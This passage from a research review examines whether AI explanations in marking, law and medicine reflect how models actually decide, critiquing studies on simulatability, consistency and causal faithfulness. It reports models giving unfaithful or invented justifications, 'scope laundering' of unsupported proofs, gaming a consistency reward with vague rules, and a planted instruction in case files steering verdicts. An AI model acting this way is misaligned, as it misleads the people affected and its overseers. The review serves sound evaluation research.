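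2. The researchers find another case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Five other language models predict the tested model's answer to the second case. They do this once knowing only its answer to the first case, and once with its explanation as well.
4. The tested model answers the second case, and the researchers count the correct predictions.

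Let A₀ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the errors removed. A negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

Taking the second case from real data avoids some of the problems with edited cases. For example, when Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' concept-editing method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records.

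They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Three of the seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The others covered income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, so none tested legal reasoning or teaching. Explanations improved the predictors' results for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations had no clear benefit or made predictions worse.

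The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Each model answered each case only once, so some of the misleading explanations may be due to chance.

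Any sensible explanation might have helped the predictors, whichever model wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
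| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were reliably better in all five families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks, which counts against Sarkar's claim of impossibility. But the outsiders' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the gain is not evidence that a model has special insight into its own answers. The outsiders' explanations may well have been accurate, since different models probably weigh a patient's features in similar ways.

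The size of the gain also depends on whether the predictor uses the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined a related test in which language models predict the labels that a text classifier assigns. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the true label would match the classifier only 50% of the time. On several datasets, predictors told only the task and the class names already matched it more than 70% of the time, and explanations added little. Predictors scored 0.712 both with an explanation listing words that counted in favour of the class "dentist", such as "teeth", and with one listing words that counted against it, such as "professor".

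The predictors may have classified the texts themselves and made little use of the explanations. When Poché and colleagues then hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation was a dummy that only revealed which class each label stood for. Mayne and colleagues avoid crediting such guesses by subtracting the baseline, but that doesn't make a predictor use an explanation. Hase and Potts reduced this problem in their broader tests by keeping only questions on which the predictor and the tested model disagreed about the correct answer. A predictor that relied on its own answer would then wrongly predict the tested model's.

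### A consistent explanation can be invented

Suppose a marking model gives 2 out of 2 to any answer of more than 30 words and 1 out of 2 to any shorter one, but always explains the mark by the number of causes the student named. Students who name two causes usually write more, so the explanation fits most answers.

| Script | Correct mark under the stated rule | Mark the model gives |
|---|---|---|
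| 20 words, one cause | 1 | 1 |
| 45 words, two causes | 2 | 2 |
| 20 words, two causes | 2 | 1 |
| 45 words, one cause | 1 | 2 |

If the school tests only scripts like the first two, every explanation is true of the script and agrees with the mark. The model can even pass a test in which the tester adds a second cause, because the extra sentence also makes the script longer. Only scripts like the last two reveal the problem, and a tester who doesn't suspect that length affects the mark has no particular reason to write them.

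Sarkar describes a legal case in which ChatGPT gave consistent but false answers. Lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said no. These replies did not explain how the model had produced the cases, but they agreed with each other and with the original answer.

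So a consistency test alone can't show that a company explained the procedure it actually applied, as the court required in the CK case.

### Does a contradiction prove that an explanation is unfaithful?

Parcalabescu and Frank hold that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. If so, every contradiction should reveal an unfaithful explanation. Inferring unfaithfulness from a contradiction is safer than inferring faithfulness from consistency, but it can also be wrong. For example, the model could faithfully explain to one student that triggers earn no points, then give another student a point for naming the assassination.

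The explanation may just be badly worded. The model may have withheld the point because the first student didn't explain the trigger's effects, but left that condition out of its explanation. Or the second student may be a legitimate exception, perhaps because he described how the assassination drew in allied countries. Medicine has many such exceptions. For example, a doctor may reduce later doses of an antibiotic for a patient with poor kidney function but give the first dose in full.

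The second mark may also be a random error that disappears when the tester submits the script again. In a long conversation, a teacher might have added between the two marks that the rubric accepts triggers, in which case the model should change its mark. The provider might also have replaced the model overnight.

Even a contradiction that survives all these checks proves only that the model doesn't apply its stated rule to everyone. The rule may still have determined the first student's mark. That possibility matters to a researcher studying faithfulness, but much less to the student, who has evidence of unequal treatment either way.

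A failure by omission, such as not mentioning a planted hint that changed the answer, is weaker evidence. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that a test with planted hints labelled at least 80% of explanations from three small models unfaithful. They argue that many of these explanations were only incomplete, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer.

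To support this, they applied two other tests to the failed explanations. In one, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed 60%. In the other, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama 3.2 3B, this changed the answer for at least half of the explanations they could test. These results show that the written reasoning was connected to the answer, but not that a reader could have learned from it why the model chose that answer.

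Zaman and Srivastava also had the models generate many explanations for each question. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in the formatting of examples, generating more explanations hardly raised this chance. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that failure to mention the professor's hint often reflects incompleteness. However, a chance of only 13% per explanation would produce Gemma's figure, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. A student normally receives one explanation, so she would still usually not learn about the hint.

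### How does repeated sampling separate instability from contradiction?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a tester shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Suppose a tester changes only a student's name, which shouldn't affect the mark. The model awards the second point with probability p for the original script and q for the changed one. If the tester runs each version once, the chance that the two marks differ is

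p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p).

| Point awarded, original script | Point awarded, changed name | Chance that two single runs differ | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | Instability |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Instability |
| 90% | 30% | 66% | Mostly the name |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | The name |

Any of these rows could produce two different marks. Running each version 20 times gives rough estimates of p and q. If the model awards the point in 18 of 20 runs, the true probability could be from about 68% to 99%. That is precise enough to distinguish 90% from 30%, but not 90% from 80%.

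The same method works for follow-up questions. Suppose the model's stated rule is that triggers earn no points. If it awards a point for a trigger in 19 of 20 runs, it consistently contradicts that rule. If it does so in 10 of 20, it has no settled answer that could contradict the rule. The tester should use the same settings as the school, because a lower temperature could hide variation that students will encounter.

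Wording can also cause variation. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that asking for an explanation can affect its accuracy. A tester can measure this variation by running rewordings of the original script that keep its meaning. Changing the name on the script matters only if it shifts the marks more than these rewordings do.

Mayne and colleagues used repeated answers to estimate how much of the unpredictability in their study came from randomness. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest comes from the explanations or from predictors that didn't make full use of them.

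Instability is still a fault, since two students with identical scripts may get different marks. A school could address it by having the model mark each script several times and taking the most common result, but this wouldn't help if the model reliably breaks its own rule.

### How many flags are right?

Suppose a school checks 10,000 explanations with a detector that catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of consistent explanations. The detector is fairly good, but how far the school can trust a flag depends on how common contradictions are. The figures in the table are invented.

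| Explanations that contradict | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (2,000) | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% (500) | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 0.5% (50) | 40 | 498 | 7% |

In the middle row, teachers would have to read 875 explanations to find 400 contradictions, and would miss another 100 that the detector didn't flag. As models improve and contradictions become rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, even if the detector stays the same.

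The school also can't report the share of flagged explanations as the contradiction rate. In the middle row, the detector flags 8.75% of explanations when only 5% are contradictory. If the school knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of contradictions caught − false-alarm rate).

The estimated true rate is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the detector wrongly flags 6% of consistent explanations rather than 5%, the same number of flags implies a true rate of only 3.7%. The school should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on many of its own scripts, since a detector that works well on short commonsense answers may do worse on essays.

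A test that finds no contradictions leaves some uncertainty too. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding none in n independent explanations is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 explanations, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a teacher who reads 300 explanations and finds no contradictions can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean about 100 contradictory explanations among 10,000 scripts.

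Dividing 3 by the number of explanations gives a quick approximation of this limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 explanations. If the teacher notices only 80% of contradictions, the limit for 300 explanations rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The calculation assumes a random sample. Thirty explanations for each of ten scripts make 300, but they are weak evidence about other scripts.

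### Why does training on a test weaken it?

A test is useful if models with faithful explanations tend to pass and others tend to fail. But a model trained to pass may learn to do so without giving faithful explanations. *Self-CTRL* reports this problem in training that rewarded consistency between a model's stated rules and its behaviour. Without safeguards, the model often ended up stating that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is consistent with almost any behaviour. A marking model could similarly justify every mark by writing that it rewards good answers. A model that says it refuses every request, and does, would also be perfectly consistent.

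The researchers countered this by requiring each rule to specify what the model would and wouldn't write, and under what conditions. They also penalised needless refusals. These safeguards did not always work. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so the training data hardly tested the limits of its rules, and a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

They then measured NSG on 400 new requests, using a Gemini model to predict whether the trained model would refuse. The table also shows how often the model failed a test with harmful requests.

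| What the training changed | NSG | Failures on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Explanations and behaviour | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 0.5% |

Training only the explanations raised NSG the most, to 0.81. The consistency score used as the reward rose under all three kinds of training, but after behaviour training the explanations made Gemini's predictions worse. The researchers suggest that the rules remained vague, so the model that judged consistency during training interpreted them differently from Gemini. The formula may exaggerate the fall, because a small loss has a large effect when predictions are already accurate. For example, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 87% gives an NSG of −0.30. Still, a developer that reported only the reward would have announced an improvement in consistency and missed the decline in Gemini's predictions.

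The result for explanation training is much better evidence, because the requests were new and a different model made the predictions. But even a real improvement may be narrow. Hase and Potts found that training on hints in favour of an answer barely helped with hints against one. If a school's supplier has trained its model on planted hints, the school should test it on something else, such as pairs of scripts in which only one cause differs, and keep those scripts out of the supplier's training data.

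## What have tests of legal explanations found?

A legal explanation usually cites an authority, such as a statute, a precedent or a contract clause, and readers assume that the verdict depends on it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this assumption by replacing the authority and leaving the facts of the case unchanged.

### Does the verdict depend on the authority?

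In the researchers' example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. A model has to decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then has to decide whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. If the verdict depends on the article, the model should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

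The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, though they ran the largest on only two of the four benchmarks. Each model judged 30 cases per benchmark. The ranges in the table run from the model whose verdict changed least often to the one whose verdict changed most often.

| Benchmark | What the model decides | What the researchers replaced | Verdict changed | Verdict changed when the correct answers differed |
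|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether the facts violate an article of the Convention | Article 8 with Article 3 | 31.0% to 58.6% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court case concerns a given area of law | Criminal procedure with economic activity | 30.0% to 76.7% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given term | Notice of compelled disclosure with a ban on solicitation | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
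| CaseHOLD | Which of five rulings fits an excerpt from a US court decision | The name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% | – |

The instructions required the models to name the authority they relied on, and they named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of responses. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. But the naming rate was likely to be high anyway, because the prompt contained the authority and the model only had to repeat it. On SCOTUS, the "authority" is a subject area, which no judge would cite as the basis for a decision.

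To find out when the verdict formed, the researchers also read the models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next token. After each sentence of reasoning, they converted these numbers into scores for the possible verdicts. A verdict counted only if it scored at least 1.5 times as high as the runner-up. They dated the decision to the first sentence from which the leading verdict stayed the same until the end. For example, if the readings for five successive sentences were "unclear", "violation", "no violation", "violation" and "violation", the decision would date from the fourth.

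No model's verdict settled before the model named the authority. This proves little, because the models usually named it in their opening sentence and the hidden states were first read at the end of that sentence. After the verdict settled, some models almost always named the authority again and others almost never did. A model can use an article without repeating its name, so the researchers don't treat the lack of a second mention as proof that the model ignored the article. The changes in the verdict are therefore better evidence than the hidden states.

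### Must a verdict that survives the change be unfaithful?

The same verdict is often correct under both authorities, such as when the facts violate neither article. The last column of the table therefore covers only cases in which the correct answers differ. A model that made no mistakes would change its verdict in every one of these cases, and no model came close to doing so.

Ordinary mistakes could explain part of the gap. A model that was right 80% of the time under each article, with unrelated errors, would change its verdict in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of these cases. A model that guessed would change it in 50%. The models were bad at telling the authorities apart, but a model that misjudges what Article 3 covers can get the same score as one that ignores the article. Llama 3 8B changed its verdict in only 21.4% of these cases on ECHR, well below the rate for guessing, so it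 seems to have judged the facts in much the same way whichever article the question named.

The low rates on CaseHOLD are weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, because the test changed only the precedent's name and left the rest of the excerpt intact. The surrounding text may be enough to identify the ruling, so a lawyer who read the excerpt with the name blacked out would probably choose the same one. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the citation may have been redundant.

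Legal conclusions also often have more than one basis. If a lease and a statute both require a landlord to return a deposit, a model may still rule for the tenant after a tester removes the statute it cited. To find out whether the statute mattered, the tester would have to remove the lease clause too.

A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the law. When the researchers reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning, between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts changed. When they replaced the article with an invented authority, between 10.0% and 51.7% changed. Both Qwen models changed their verdicts more often with the invented authority than with Article 3. Some of what looks like attention to the law may therefore be sensitivity to any change in the prompt, and the researchers say they have not resolved this.

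They also hid a false "registry note" in the facts that instructed the model to find a violation. The five models they tested returned that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. Many of these cases would have ended that way anyway, and the note changed the model's own earlier verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. Even the lower figure matters in litigation, because each side writes some of the documents that a model would read. If the explanation discusses the right article fluently, the other side cannot tell from it that an instruction in the file decided the case.

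### Reporting a proof that the logic doesn't support

Contracts allow a stricter test, because a program can check whether a conclusion follows from a clause once both are in formal logic. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, had five models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logical formulas. They then ran the formulas through Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of statements can all be true at once. If P is the clause and H is a claim about the contract, then:

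- P entails H if P and "not H" cannot both be true.
- P contradicts H if P and H cannot both be true.
- Otherwise, the relation is neutral.

One clause in the study allows a company to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The study pairs this clause with a similar claim, that the company may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. If a manufacturer tells a supplier its costs over the phone so that the supplier can quote a price, and the agreement never mentions quotes, the supplier can use the costs for a quote under the clause, but the claim is false. If the agreement does state the purpose, both can be true, so the correct label is "neutral". The clause would entail the claim only on the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of every disclosure.

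The researchers also told the models to classify the formulas by running the Z3 solver, and compared their answers with what Z3 returned. They call it "scope laundering" when a model reports entailment or contradiction but the solver returns "neutral". A model that reported a proof of entailment for the clause above would be doing this. The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid translations, Qwen's rate falls to 28.6%.

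The explanation conflicts with the answer here because the formulas are supposed to be the reasons for the answer, but the answer doesn't follow from them. This is also hard to spot. A lawyer can compare a clause with a plain-English argument, but few lawyers could check a page of formulas, and many might trust the answer more because of them.

Scope laundering shows that a model didn't have the proof it reported, but its answer may still be right about the contract. All five models matched the human labels more often than the solver did when it used their translations. The figures were 83.0% and 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 69.1% and 48.3% for Qwen. The solver depended on translations that sometimes left out assumptions or added obligations that weren't in the contract. A client who only wants the most likely reading of a clause might therefore do better with the model's answer than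 with the solver's.

People also fill gaps in contracts without saying so. When the researchers relabelled part of an existing dataset by the strict definitions, 71 examples changed from "entailment" to "neutral", mostly because the original label relied on an unstated assumption. Their own two annotators agreed on 81% of labels. The researchers suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle the question, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the example, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of each disclosure.

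### Different winners from the same question

Some legal questions have no agreed answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. A language model summarised each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names. The researchers then asked the tested models 20 times, in identical words, who should win each case.

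| Model | Questions on which it named different winners |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |
| o1 | 14 of 50 (28%) |

The researchers set the temperature to 0 for the first three models, which should make the answers as repeatable as possible, but they couldn't do this for o1. A question counted as inconsistent if even one of its 20 answers differed, and many of the questions counted for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to that minimum.

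The models answered one question much less consistently. Colorado had barred anyone from obtaining the names of people charged with traffic and alcohol offences in order to send them advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a treatment programme argued that this violated their right to free speech. Over 20 runs each, GPT-4o split 12 to 8, Claude 11 to 9 and Gemini 10 to 10. The deciding issue was whether the restriction went further than the state's interest required. The models found that it did not when they ruled for Colorado, and that it did when they ruled for the challengers.

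A legal expert read pairs of opposed answers like these and found no unsound analysis. The models gave the arguments different weight from one run to the next. Each explanation supported its own verdict, so the opposed answers show instability.

The opposing explanations are still a problem for the person who loses. Suppose the lawyers are told that they lost because the restriction is no wider than necessary. That doesn't explain the result, because the same model could have found the opposite from the same facts and ruled for them. If they appeal, they will be challenging a finding that the model might not repeat if it ran again. Another firm with an identical case might win. A party that can run the model could also repeat the question until the model rules in its favor, then show the court only that explanation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who decided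 a child custody case by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench.

These cases also divided the judges, so no model could be expected to find a clear winner, and the models agreed with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time. The study provides little evidence about routine questions. But an appeals court publishes the dissent along with the judgment, so the parties can see that the case was close, which they can't learn from one fluent answer from a model. A tool could provide some of that information by asking the model the question 20 times and reporting, for example, that Colorado won 12 times.

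Models' answers are also unstable on questions that have an official answer. *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all since superseded, on questions from the US bar exam and tests of rationality. Each model answered each question 12 times over 30 days. In one question, police asked a murder suspect's aunt where they could find firearms, and she fetched a pistol. GPT-4 first answered that the pistol was admissible because a private citizen had obtained it. On a second attempt at the same question, it answered that the pistol was inadmissible because the aunt had acted as an agent of the police. The answer key supports only the first answer.

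The researchers measured how often a model repeated an answer and how consistent it was across related questions. GPT-4 scored a perfect 1.00 for repetition on some legal questions but only 0.50 on a probability puzzle about medical testing. Some answers to that puzzle contradicted the explanations that came with them, but the researchers don't report how often this happened on the legal questions. The scores also don't justify the paper's title, because changes in a model's answers don't show how it reached any of them.

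### Are newer models more stable?

Nobody appears to have repeated the identical-prompt test on the leading models of 2026. In the closest study, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had recent models act as judges in 15 cases that had divided real judges. Five cases came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. Other models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. The researchers varied which arguments each judging model read, and in what order, to measure how much this affected the verdict. This differs from repeating the same prompt, so the study can't show whether the rates in the table have fallen.

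Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) is about ordinary meaning, which judges consider when they interpret the words of a law or contract. It compared nine wordings of each question. Llama 70B gave the same judgment for all nine on just 3 questions, and GPT-4 did so on 5. The paper warns of "prompt shopping", in which someone keeps rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want.

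Models also change over time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports tests of whether models could apply fixed rules with nested exceptions, such as those that decide whether a claim is covered. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on one set in March and 98.5% in April, under the same name. GPT-5.4 later got all 74 cases in another set right, including a type it had previously failed. The paper promotes a competing rule-based program, which is a reason to stress the models' unreliability, although these changes were improvements. The tests measured answers, not explanations, but a law firm that tested a model in March could not have relied on those results in April.

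In the March tests, no model wrongly approved an applicant or a claim. The mistakes were wrongful refusals, the decisions people are most likely to contest and most need explained correctly.

### Who decides whether a legal explanation is good enough?

Any benchmark for legal explanations needs someone to judge them. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compared a legal expert's judgments with those of three language models. A small classifier predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and two programs picked out the passages that seemed to drive its prediction. These passages served as the explanations, so a language model did not write them. For comparison, another legal expert chose passages from the same ten cases by hand.

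The first expert then judged whether each set of passages supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one. Nine of the ten sets from one program failed both tests, as did seven of the ten from the other. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Yet the program with seven failures had the best scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness, which test how the classifier's confidence changes when it is given only the chosen passages or everything except them. The passages may have accurately reflected the prediction but been useless as legal reasons, because the classifier may have relied on patterns that no lawyer would accept.

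The language models were poor substitutes for the expert. Llama 3.1 70B agreed most closely with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. Mixtral scored 0.22, and Gemma scored −0.03, which is no better than chance. The best score was 0.29 on whether the passages supported a violation. These figures are rough because there were only 30 sets of passages, and Llama's 0.40 could plausibly be anything from 0.05 to 0.71. Stronger models might do better, but a developer who used one of these to score legal explanations could easily reward explanations that a lawyer would reject.

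The expert's view isn't a perfect standard either. Four legal experts worked through twelve pilot decisions and settled their disagreements before agreeing on what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. In the main test, one expert made all the judgments, so the study didn't measure how often a second lawyer would have agreed.

Even the verdicts in a benchmark can be wrong. Namazov and colleagues found that an older collection of human rights cases labelled 3,549 of its training cases as showing no violation, but only 652 of those labels were correct. The Court had declared most of the other cases inadmissible, so it never decided whether a violation had occurred. The ECHR benchmark in *Cited but Not Consulted* builds partly on that collection, so some of the answers it treats as correct may be unreliable too.

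### Did anyone test the products that lawyers use?

None of these studies tested a product made for lawyers. Sadhu and colleagues ran research models on their own computers, and six of the seven had 14 billion parameters or fewer. The contract study used general-purpose models, including a commercial model from Anthropic. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results are the closest to legal practice, because companies build legal products on models like the ones they tested. However, they sent their questions directly to the models rather than through a legal product, and the developers have since released newer models.

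A legal product adds its own instructions and may search a database for statutes and cases before the model answers. The search could make explanations more reliable by giving the model the text of the law, but it could also make them less stable if it returns different cases each time. A firm can check for instability by submitting the same file 20 times and comparing which party wins, which authorities are cited and what reasons are given. It could then remove the authority that the product cites most often, along with any other document that supports the same conclusion, and see whether the verdict changes.

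## What have tests of medical explanations found?

Most tests of medical explanations use exam questions, which describe a patient in a paragraph and offer a fixed list of answers. This format suits interventions, because a tester can delete one finding from the paragraph and see whether the model picks a different answer. But the format leaves out much of what doctors do, such as deciding what to ask the patient or reading notes that colleagues wrote over several weeks.

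### Do the cited findings decide the answer?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to reason step by step, choose one of five answers and list the clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers then removed one listed concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if the answer changed, and scored each reply as

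CFS = number of concepts whose removal changed the answer / number of concepts listed.

The causal faithfulness score (CFS) averaged 0.233, meaning that removing a single concept the model had listed left its answer unchanged about four times in five.

One question asks what an examination will most likely find in a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose a low level of parathyroid hormone as its answer.

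| Concept that GPT-4o-mini listed | Answer after removal | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal features at birth | Same | No |
| Heart defects | Different | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Same | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Yes |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Different | Yes |

Three of the five concepts passed, giving a score of 0.60. Bolla and colleagues describe the two that failed as post-hoc rationalisations. That may be fair for the mother's substance use. But the model could have used the jaw and palate as well as the heart defect, even if the heart defect alone was enough for its answer.

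The last two rows are harder to interpret because DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are conclusions the model drew. The case as the paper quotes it mentions neither, apart from the answer option about parathyroid hormone. If there was nothing to remove, GPT-4o-mini may have answered the same question differently the second time. Its answer also changed for one of three rewordings that kept the clinical details. The paper does not describe a control in which the researchers repeated the question unchanged, so it may count some concepts as causal only because the model's answers were unstable.

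The score also varied with the kind of concept. Removing a symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% for diseases, 26.1% for diagnostic findings, 31.1% for treatments and 31.8% for anatomy. Bolla and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to be cautious about explanations that rely mainly on symptoms. The evidence is modest, because the analysis covered only 156 symptoms and the gap between symptoms and diseases could easily be due to chance. Exam questions also tend to list several symptoms of the same illness, so when one is removed, the others are often enough to reach the same answer.

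### Can accuracy or agreement vouch for an explanation?

In all six models, the concepts listed for right answers had lower scores than those listed for wrong ones, although the difference for OpenBioLLM was not statistically significant.

| Model | Accuracy | Runs giving the same answer | CFS, right answers | CFS, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87% | 96% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
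| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 92% | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55% | 73% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Bolla and colleagues suggest that the models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. Unstable answers could produce the same pattern. Models usually have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so those answers are more likely to change on a second run, which would make even an irrelevant fact look causal.

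The same problem affects the finding about repetition. The more often a model repeated its answer to a question, the lower its CFS (a correlation of −0.47). This could mean that the model relied on a stable shortcut, as the researchers suggest, or only that removing one fact is unlikely to change an answer the model gives consistently. Either way, a doctor who gets the same answer ten times can't conclude that the model's stated reasons led to it. Another reason for caution is Mancoridis and Hitzig's finding that more consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes.

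Agreement between models on an answer is also weak evidence that they share the same reasons. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the overlap between their lists of concepts averaged 0.088. For comparison, two lists of five concepts with one in common contain nine different concepts, so their overlap would be 1/9, or 0.11.

Measuring the overlap between models' lists of reasons exaggerates their disagreement. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by 0.03 to 0.13, but its reasoning texts scored 0.66 to 0.89 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. Much of the difference is probably wording, such as "heart defects" in one list and "single great vessel" in another. A hospital that uses one model to check another should compare their reasons, but it needs a reader who can recognise synonyms.

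Some conflicts can't be attributed to wording. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* reports that when the models changed their answers between sessions, they often gave the same reason for choosing an option in one session and rejecting it in another. One question involved a child who refuses chemotherapy against her family's wishes. In one session, GPT-4o said it was too early to involve an ethics committee because nobody had assessed whether the child could decide for herself. In another, it recommended the committee as a way to mediate.

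### Why can a sound explanation look idle?

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three commercial models that people often ask for medical advice. They used 100 MedQA questions and model versions that the developers have since replaced. Each model explained its answer in at most five steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked again. They counted a step as causal only if the answer changed. The test removes the evidence for a reasoning step, although it is often described as deleting the step itself.

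| Model | Accuracy on full questions | Steps that counted as causal | Removals that spoiled a right answer | Removals that corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, which they see as a sign of unfaithful explanations. But the last column covers only the questions a model first got wrong (8 for ChatGPT, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini). Across all 100 questions, removing steps harmed more answers than it helped. For ChatGPT, it changed about 4.6% of answers from right to wrong (0.92 × 5%) and about 2.5% from wrong to right (0.08 × 31%). A model unsure of a wrong answer may also get it right on a second try with nothing removed.

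The finding that only about one step in ten was causal is more solid, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the other nine. One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large bubbles filled with microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The three steps in the explanation were the infections, the hair and skin, and the blood cells.

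The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still gave "his bacterial infections" as the reason the boy had been in hospital several times. Even without that sentence, the model could have guessed that he had an immune disorder, because all five answer options were immune disorders.

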